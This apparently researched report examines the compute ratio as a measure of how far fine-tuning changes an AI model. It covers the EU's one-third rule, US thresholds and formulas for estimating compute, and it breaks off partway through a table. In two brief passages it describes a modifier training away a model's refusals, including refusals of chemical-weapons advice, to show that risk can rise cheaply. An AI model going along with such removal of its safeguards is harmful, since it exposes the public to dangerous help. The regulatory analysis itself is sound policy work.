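# Measuring the size of a fine-tuning modification by compute relative to pretraining: strengths, shortcomings and alternatives

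## Fine-tuning, training compute and the ratio between them

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of building a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most organisations that want a model for medicine, law or programming therefore modify somebody else's. Some modifications are slight, but others change the model so much that its original documentation and safety tests no longer cover it, and then it matters who has to write new documentation and run new tests. One way to measure the size of a modification is the compute ratio, which is the computation used for the modification divided by the computation used to train the original model.

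### Weights and pretraining

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing nodes. Each connection between nodes has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one node acts on the next. ("Parameter" means the same thing here.) A small language model has around a billion weights, and the largest have far more. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model.

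Training sets a model's weights. A training program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs fall from the targets, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with batch after batch. Pretraining, the first stage, uses huge quantities of raw text, code, images or audio. At this stage, a language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

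Developers then put the base model through post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that pretraining produces a raw model that is good at predicting text, and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

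A downstream modifier is a person or organisation, other than the original provider, that modifies a model. Modifiers usually start after the provider has finished training the model, so the "original model" in the compute ratio is the model just before the modification, including any post-training by the provider.

### Ways of changing a model

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house science service, classifies fine-tuning by the signal the model trains on and the parameters that training changes.

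Fine-tuning methods differ in their training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier supplies inputs paired with good outputs, such as instructions with example answers, and trains the model to reproduce the outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts the weights towards answers that score well. The scores may come from human judges or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Continued pretraining applies the original pretraining method to more raw text or code, such as a large archive of legal documents. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. This can take very little training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading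 model.

Training on any of these signals can update every weight, which is full fine-tuning, or only a small set of numbers. The best-known way to train fewer numbers is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Suppose one layer of a model has a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can instead train two matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The saving in computation is much smaller, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model.

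Some modifications involve little or no training. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Pruning deletes weights or whole components that seem to contribute little. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model takes up less memory. Pruning and quantisation usually make a model somewhat worse, but people use them because the smaller model is cheaper to run. Unlearning, a family of techniques for removing particular knowledge from a model, often does involve training.

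All of these change the weights or add trained parameters to them, but many useful changes do neither. Better prompts can improve a model's answers considerably, as can tools such as a web browser, or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes and act over many steps. Another such change is to sample several answers and pick the best. It helps here to distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that wraps models in a chat interface, filters and web access. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that when ChatGPT remembers a user's preferences from one conversation to the next, only the input to the model has changed. By contrast, if a model on someone's laptop keeps retraining itself on its owner's habits, its weights change.

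Prompt tuning doesn't fall clearly on either side of the boundary. It leaves the original weights alone but uses training to find a string of numbers to put in front of every input, so there is some computation to count. Not everyone draws the boundary at the weights, either. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts anyone who adds scaffolding to another company's model as a downstream developer, because scaffolding can also make a model more dangerous. Adding scaffolding uses no training compute, so a measure based on training compute would put its size at zero.

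### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes big differences easy to miss, since 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23.

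The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimates that training one small language model took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model was trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips, a type common in AI data centres, and the estimate assumes the chips ran at half their peak speed. At that rate, a thousand chips would take a little over two days to perform 10^23 FLOP, nearly eight months for 10^25 and more than six years for 10^26, so developers use far more than a thousand.

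Under the EU's AI Act, a model that is trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and generates language, or turns text into images or video, will normally count as a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and carries systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to such models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

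The compute ratio itself is a simple division:

compute ratio = training compute of the modification ÷ training compute of the original model

One of the models in the Commission's annex has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a company continues pretraining that model on another 120 billion tokens of technical manuals, changing all its weights. The model's size and the training method are the same, so each token takes as much compute as before. Training on 1% as many tokens therefore takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, a compute ratio of 0.01. To reach a ratio of one third, the company would have to train on 4 trillion tokens.

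The ratio does not show how much compute a modification used in absolute terms. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to pretrain, a modification using 1% of that compute takes 10^24 FLOP, which is more than five times the compute used to pretrain the 2.5-billion-parameter model in the example. The modification to that smaller model has the same ratio, 0.01.

### Effort spent and change produced

People who ask how big a modification is usually want to know how much the model has changed. That is hard to measure, so compute, which is easy to measure, serves as a proxy. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Pacchiardi and colleagues list compute as one of several proxies, along with the money spent, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change in the weights.

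"How far the model has changed" can refer to a change in at least three things: capability, propensity and risk. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do. A locksmith, for example, is able to open your front door but is unlikely to break in. Risk is how likely the model is to contribute to harm and how bad that harm would be. It depends on the model's capability and propensity, who can get access to it, and what safeguards surround it.

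A model's capabilities and its propensity to cause harm can change independently. According to Williams and colleagues, a modification can raise risk by improving the model's capabilities or by weakening the original developer's safety features, and either can happen by accident. Their example of the latter is a downstream developer who overrides a model's training to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons. The model may know no more chemistry than before, but its risk is very different because its propensity to give such advice has changed.

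Three modifications of the same model could each have a compute ratio of 0.01 but different purposes and effects. One trains the model on radiology reports and makes it better at radiology. Another trains away its refusals. A third uses unlearning to remove its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, which makes it safer. The ratio does not indicate what the training was for or whether it changed the model for better or worse.

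Direction also matters because some changes take less compute than others. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding new skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so a given amount of compute might produce a modest improvement or a drastic loss. The amount also depends on the method, since LoRA and full fine-tuning use different amounts of compute to reach a similar result. The same study treats compute as inapplicable to quantisation, though quantisation can change the model's behaviour. The ratio may still be useful if compute tracks the size of the change often enough, which has to be tested by experiment. Pacchiardi and colleagues take the same view and propose a protocol for testing it, but set no threshold of their own.

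### Three uses of a size measure

Whether the compute ratio is a good enough proxy for the size of a modification depends on how that size is used. People use it to decide who is legally responsible for the modified model, to decide whether to test the model again, and to predict harm, and a proxy that is adequate for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

A company planning a training run needs to know in advance whether the run will give it new legal duties, and a regulator who later examines the same records should reach the same answer. It is also important that the threshold for these duties be inexpensive to apply, because downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, and most could not run a serious programme of tests just to find out whether the law applies to them. Some misclassification is tolerable, as long as the threshold is clear and there is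 a way to handle exceptions.

A measure used to decide whether to test a model again does not have to be accurate about how much the model has changed, because the tests will show that, but it does have to avoid misses. A miss can put an untested and dangerous model into use, while a false alarm only leads to an extra round of testing, so it makes sense to set the trigger low and accept some false alarms. The trigger can also be qualitative. For high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the AI Act, a new assessment is required when an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this does not carry over directly to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

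Under the Commission's guidelines, any change the original provider makes to its own model after the main pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle. Even a very high compute ratio therefore does not create a new provider, though the model may have changed enough to need new tests.

Predicting harm is by far the most demanding use of a measure of fine-tuning. The measure has to track risk across different methods of modification, distinguish increases in risk from decreases, and come with an estimate of its error. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a related idea, a guaranteed limit on how much a model's behaviour can change after a given amount of fine-tuning. They know of no technique that provides one and are sceptical that anyone will develop one soon, because the effect of new data on a deep learning model generally can't be predicted before the model has trained on it. If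 they are right, nobody will be able to determine how dangerous a fine-tuned model is from compute alone.

The European Commission uses the compute ratio for legal purposes. Its indicative criterion is that a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the ratio exceeds one third. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out the interpretation of the AI Act on which it will base its enforcement. They have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

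## Laws and guidelines that set a threshold for modifications

The AI Act itself has no threshold for modifications. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, mentions that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but neither the recital nor any article specifies how much modification that takes. This matters because the Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market under their own name. If every fine-tuned model counted as new, a hobbyist who trained a model on family recipes and sold access to it could be a provider. If none did, a company could train somebody else's model for as long as the original developer had and still have no duties as a provider.

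The Commission started from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. For example, converting a lathe into a milling machine may make it a new product, but repainting it does not. The Commission then had to decide what kind of change to an AI model is equivalent to such a conversion.

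### The April 2025 draft

The first proposal appeared in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its draft already used one third, but as a fraction of fixed legal thresholds. The Office proposed at the time to treat a model that generates text or images as general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, so anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify such a model would presumably become a provider. The threshold for the additional duties that come with systemic risk was a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^24.

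The draft also had a cumulative test. If the original model was not a model with systemic risk, and the modifier knew its training compute or could reasonably be expected to know it, the modifier had to add that compute to the compute used for the modification. If the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier had to meet the duties for models with systemic risk. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, so the modified model's risks would otherwise go unexamined.

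A fixed compute threshold is easier to exceed when modifying a larger model, because training on the same data takes more compute. A company that trains a 2.5-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens of technical manuals uses 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which would have been below the draft's threshold. Training a 250-billion-parameter model on the same manuals would use 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, sixty times the threshold.

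### The one-third rule

The European Commission's final guidelines of 18 July 2025 kept the one-third fraction but changed the quantity it applies to. Legally, a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (paragraph 63, though some of the document's own cross-references point to paragraph 60). If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, fixed thresholds apply instead.

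The change made the rule much looser. The Commission had also raised the general-purpose threshold to 10^23 FLOP, so even for a model that only just qualifies as general-purpose, the modification threshold is now one third of that, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, ten times higher than in the draft. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the draft would have made a modifier a provider at a compute ratio of about 0.00003 and added the systemic-risk duties at about 0.03. Under the final rule, both sets of duties begin only above a ratio of one third.

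The threshold for modifications is only indicative, so its result can be disputed. The European Commission says that its separate compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose can have exceptions in both directions. It doesn't say this about modifications, but it does say that it will always have to assess individual cases. A company that spent 40% of the original compute on more text of the same kind, and ended up with nearly the same model, could therefore argue that there was no significant change. The Commission could also argue that a modification using 5% of the original compute had changed the model's systemic risk enough to count as significant.

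The European Commission uses firmer wording in its FAQ, where it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with using more than a third of the original compute. A small developer who relied on the FAQ would probably read one third as a strict threshold. It may work as one in practice, because a regulator that wanted to pursue a developer well below it would have to explain why it was departing from its own criterion.

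### The Commission's reasons

The Commission justifies its threshold by the duties that apply above it. It expects a model modified with this much compute to behave differently enough that regulators, and companies building on the model, need new documentation. A modification this large has probably also used a lot of data, which matters for the duties on copyright and on summarising the training content. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should account for smaller modifications in its risk assessment.

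These reasons support having a threshold but do little to show that it should be one third. The European Commission says it expects a significant change from modifications above this threshold, but it cites no experiments. Three months earlier, the AI Office had expected a significant change in generality and capabilities from any modification above 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For an original model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the final rule sets the threshold at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times higher, based on nearly the same reasoning.

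The argument for a relative threshold is better. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A given dataset therefore takes more compute to train on when the model is larger, even though the modifier is doing the same thing. Dividing by the original training compute removes the effect of size:

compute ratio ≈ (parameters × new examples) ÷ (parameters × original examples) = new examples ÷ original examples

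If both models in the technical manuals example were originally trained on 12 trillion tokens, each modification has a ratio of 0.01, whatever the model's size. The European Commission wanted this equal treatment, and in particular did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. A small model has a lower threshold in FLOP, but it also takes less compute to modify.

The cancellation works only if the modifier trains the whole model in roughly the way the original developer did. It also leaves the amount of original training data in the formula. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters, but one was originally trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 12 trillion. A modifier reaches the threshold after about 333 billion tokens with the first model and 4 trillion with the second. The rule therefore treats models of different sizes alike but allows more further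 training on models that were originally trained on more data. That would make sense if such models were correspondingly harder to change, but the Commission does not argue this.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and says it may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

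### What a modifier has to do after crossing the line

It is sometimes unclear who has modified a model. Many companies fine-tune a model through an API, sending training data to the original provider, which runs the training on its own machines. The European Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the provider is the modifier, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer that never holds the weights may therefore not count as the modifier, even if it chose all the data and paid for the training.

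A modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties if the model carries no systemic risk. Recital 109 limits them to the modification. The modifier must document its changes for the AI Office and for companies that build the model into their products. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content, both covering only the data used in the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The duties to document and to appoint a representative do not apply if the modifier releases the model under a free and open-source licence, makes the weights and the information on architecture and usage public, and does not monetise the model. The duties on copyright and the content summary still apply.

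The modifier has heavier obligations if the original model carries systemic risk, because the modified model then counts as one with systemic risk too. The modifier must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. The Commission wants the compute figure to two significant figures, with an explanation of how the modifier arrived at it. The modifier must then keep evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft and attack.

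The modifier can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. A company might succeed if it had used a very long training run to turn a leading model into a narrow and much weaker one. Pointing to safeguards would not help, because the Commission treats these as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

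It is less clear whether the modifier has to assess the whole model or only the changes. In the draft, the AI Office said that a modifier should carry out the systemic-risk assessment anew for the modified model, using any available information about the original. The Commission did not repeat this in July, but it applied the limit in recital 109 only to documentation, copyright and the content summary, so a modifier probably has to assess the whole model. Assessing only the changes also seems unworkable, since what a model can be used for depends on the old and new training together.

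### The original provider's own training

The one-third rule applies only to developers who modify someone else's model, because the European Commission counts the original provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission explains that developers distil, merge and retrain their models in an interlinked process, with no clear points at which one model ends and another begins. The AI Office's April draft would instead have treated a provider's own modifications above the fixed thresholds as "distinct models" that needed separate documentation. For models with systemic risk, the modifications would also have had to change that risk significantly.

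The difference in treatment is easier to justify on grounds of responsibility than on technical grounds. An original provider that retrains its own model already has to keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, to keep assessing it. When an outsider retrains the model, the original provider may not know, so the rule for outsiders has to establish who is responsible.

But dropping the cumulative test left a small gap. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission that the model has passed the threshold for systemic risk. If a downstream modifier adds the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP instead, the compute ratio is only 0.22, so the modifier does not become a provider. Nobody has to assess the resulting model for systemic risk unless the Commission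 steps in on other grounds. The April draft would have covered this case. The gap exists only for original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a modifier who reaches 10^25 must have used more than a third of the original compute, and so becomes a provider anyway.

### The position in late 2026

Sources give different dates for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In July 2025 the Commission approved the content of a draft. The download page now offers the guidelines in all 24 official languages, alongside the English communication that approved the draft, and gives the publication date as 18 July 2025. A law firm's update from July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. Neither of the firm's dates is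 good evidence of a revision, because the update describes the same 10^23 FLOP threshold as the 2025 guidelines.

Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council of the EU had given its final approval by 29 June. The Omnibus mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. None of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects the one-third rule. The Omnibus does contain a different kind of modification threshold, for high-risk systems already in service before the new dates. The Act will apply to their operators only if the systems' designs change significantly after those dates, and the Omnibus does not define "significantly" with a number.

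The Commission's enforcement powers, in force since August 2026, also let it demand information and order a recall. The inquiries that have become public concern original developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these, including declarations of compute use. The one-third rule has the same weakness, since a modifier who calculates a ratio of 0.3 has no reason to notify anyone.

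*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments. If the threshold stays the same, more original models will be classified as posing systemic risk, and more of the people who heavily modify them will take on the heavier duties. There is also no technical standard that modifiers could follow to be legally presumed compliant. The Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

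Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not say whether someone who heavily modifies such a model today gets the same grace period. A cautious modifier would assume not, because the modified model reaches the market later and under a different provider.

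### Thresholds in American law

American legislators have mostly preferred thresholds set in absolute amounts of compute, often combined with a minimum cost. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If the fine-tuning did not meet both conditions, the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause catastrophic harm.

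For a model at the bottom of the covered range, 3 × 10^25 operations is a ratio of 0.3, close to the European figure. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the ratio is only 0.03, so the compute test would have covered relatively smaller modifications as models grew. The cost test could have had the opposite effect as chip-hours became cheaper. At the chip speed in the Commission's annex, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million chip-hours, so any modification that meets the compute threshold also meets the cost threshold as long as a chip-hour costs more than about 60 cents. Below that price, the cost test would begin to exempt modifications that the compute test alone would have caught. In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating by size and cost, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

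California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total is cumulative. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. For example, a developer that pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person has used or intends to use. On the natural reading, somebody who lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because the other company's training compute does not count toward their total.

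SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially modified", so the developer has to judge which changes qualify. The requirement covers the developer's own updates, which the European one-third rule leaves out.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation can transfer much of the original model's ability with far less compute than the original needed, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss most distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025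 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53.

The table compares how each design treats a modified or derived model.

| Rule | Design | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | Relative | More than a third of the original model's training compute | In use, not legally binding |
| AI Office draft, April 2025 | Absolute and cumulative | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP; for the systemic-risk duties, about 3 × 10^24 or a total above 10^25 | Replaced |
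| California SB 1047 | Absolute and cost-based | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Vetoed, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Cumulative | Original training plus later modifications above 10^26 operations | Law since 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Cost-based | Distillation from a frontier model, costing over $5 million | Signed in December 2025, with amendments agreed |

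In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted openly published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

An absolute threshold is the easiest of these to apply, because the modifier needs only its own records. A relative or cumulative threshold also requires the original developer's figure for training the original model, which may be secret. Invoices show cost, but cost changes with the price of chips, so the same training run could be above the threshold in one year and below it in another.

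### When a modified model is a new model

Recital 97 is about new models, but the Commission's guidelines mostly address who is responsible for a modified one. If the original provider spends half the original compute on further training, the result is still the same model under the Commission's reading of EU law. An outsider who carried out exactly the same training and placed the result on the market would presumably be the provider of a modified model, with duties of its own. The weights could be identical in both cases, so whether a model is "new" in this sense can't be determined from the model alone.

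The Blue Guide's criteria are performance, purpose and type, and those in the Commission's own test are generality, capabilities and systemic risk. All of these describe the product, while compute measures the work that went into changing it. This is a reason to doubt that any amount of compute can mark the point at which one model becomes another. For example, someone who removes a model's refusals may change its systemic risk with very little compute. They would then not count as a new provider under the compute criterion, though they might well count as one under the legal test.

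The one-third threshold is easier to defend if its only purpose is to allocate responsibility. A tax authority can set a turnover threshold without believing that businesses above it are different in kind, and a compute threshold can be useful in the same way. But the Commission also expects modifications above the threshold to bring a significant change, a prediction that could be wrong. If a modifier disputes the rule in court, the Court of Justice of the European Union will have the final say, and the one-third figure is not in the Act it would be interpreting.

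## Calculating the ratio and checking a declared figure

To apply the one-third rule, a modifier has to estimate the training compute of the modification (the numerator of the ratio) and of the original model (the denominator). The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the modifier documents its assumptions and judges the result accurate to within 30%. The annex to the Commission's guidelines gives two formulas, one based on the model and its training data and the other on the chips used. This section uses as a running example a language model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens.

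### Step 1: the original model

The simpler formula multiplies the number of parameters, P, by the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's in-house science service. The forward pass computes the model's output and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much, 4 FLOP per parameter. For the example model, 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

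D includes every repetition of the training data. The developer of Model G, a small model in the Commission's annex, trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, P is the number of parameters active at a time. A modifier who used the total instead would overstate the original compute, though the error would cancel out if they used the same total in the numerator.

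The formula also ignores the compute used to relate each token to the others in a passage, which grows with the passage's length. This usually matters little. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. But Meta trained that model mostly on passages of around 8,000 tokens. Someone who fine-tunes a model mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more needs the detailed count, because the short formula would understate the numerator by a larger percentage than the denominator.

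The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training used about 10^23 FLOP.

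Utilisation is the weak point of this method. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so a poor guess can be wrong by a factor of three. Using the wrong peak speed can also cause an error, because chips typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so the modifier has to look up the peak speed for the format the developer used.

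### When the original figure is secret

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but a modifier can often estimate it. If the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters, and the documentation may give the number of tokens or chip-hours. An estimate from pretraining tokens alone leaves out post-training, which makes the denominator too small and the ratio too high. This is the safer error for a modifier worried about missing a legal duty. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning added only about 1%, though for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 post-training took about a fifth of the total. Guesses about closed models can instead make the ratio too low, since Anthropic says that outside estimates of its training compute are usually too high.

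If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission's threshold is fixed at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for original models with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for other general-purpose models.

For most models, the fallback is much stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute. For the example model, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough for full fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens. The fallback is about seven times lower and allows only about 690 billion tokens, because it treats every original model as if it had only just reached the legal threshold. (It could be too generous for a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that the Commission had designated as carrying systemic risk on other grounds.) A modifier planning a long training run therefore has good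 reason to try to estimate the original model's compute, and a reviewer should ask whether the modifier had enough evidence for any such estimate.

### Step 2: the modification

Full fine-tuning uses the same formula as pretraining. If a company fine-tunes the example model on 500 million tokens, the numerator is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^8), or 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Dividing by the pretraining compute of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP gives a ratio of about 0.003%. It would take 10,000 such runs to reach one third.

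Since the 6 and the P cancel, the ratio for full fine-tuning is just new tokens divided by original tokens. Two models in the European Commission's own annex show how far this can depart from equal treatment of large and small models:

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.8 billion | 600 million |
| Original training tokens | 3.3 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Original training compute | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
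| New tokens needed to reach one third | 1.1 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Compute needed to reach one third | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters, yet a modifier can train it on eleven times as much text before reaching one third of its pretraining compute. Its threshold in FLOP is also higher, although the Commission expected smaller models to have lower thresholds. Developers now often train small models for far longer than their size would suggest.

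Repetition can distort the token ratio further. Fine-tuning Model G on its entire original dataset one more time would give a ratio of only 0.006, because the denominator includes 164 passes over the same text.

LoRA needs a smaller multiplier. The backward pass normally does two jobs, each costing about 2 FLOP per parameter. It carries the error back through the layers, and it works out how much each weight should change. Frozen weights don't need the latter calculation, so Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP for each of them instead of 6. The small added matrices still cost the full 6:

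C ≈ (4 × frozen parameters + 6 × added parameters) × D

When the added matrices are tiny, this comes to about two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, close to the figure of roughly 67% in Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*. The fraction rises as the matrices grow. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the research on which the guide is based, includes a LoRA configuration that adds 700 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. By the formula above, this configuration uses about three quarters as much compute as full fine-tuning.

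LoRA's lower compute doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change to the model. Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate separately for each setup. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and in reinforcement learning even the smallest possible matrices were enough. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for the added parameters to absorb. So for most ordinary fine-tuning, a modifier can get the same result with a ratio about a third lower by choosing LoRA. The difference hardly matters when the ratio is 0.003%, but it would matter for a large reinforcement-learning run near the threshold.

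In reinforcement learning the model first generates answers, called rollouts, and then trains on them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on one takes the usual 6:

C ≈ 2 × P × tokens generated + 6 × P × tokens trained on

In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, or 320,000 answers. Suppose the example model did the same with answers averaging 1,000 tokens. It would generate 320 million tokens and train on all of them, using 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP, for a ratio of 0.003%. Generation would account for a quarter of that compute. If the modifier trained on only one answer in ten, generation would account for more than three quarters of the compute used.

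Some methods also run a second copy of the model. In direct preference optimisation, a model trains on pairs of better and worse answers, while a frozen copy of the starting model provides a baseline for each pair. The extra forward pass raises the multiplier from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues calculate that this stage took 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI made from Llama 3.1 405B. The stage used about 150 million tokens, and its compute was roughly 0.001% of the original model's.

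The next table applies these formulas to the example model, ignoring the small cost of LoRA's added matrices.

| Modification of the 8-billion-parameter model | Compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on 500 million tokens | 1.6 × 10^19 | 0.002% |
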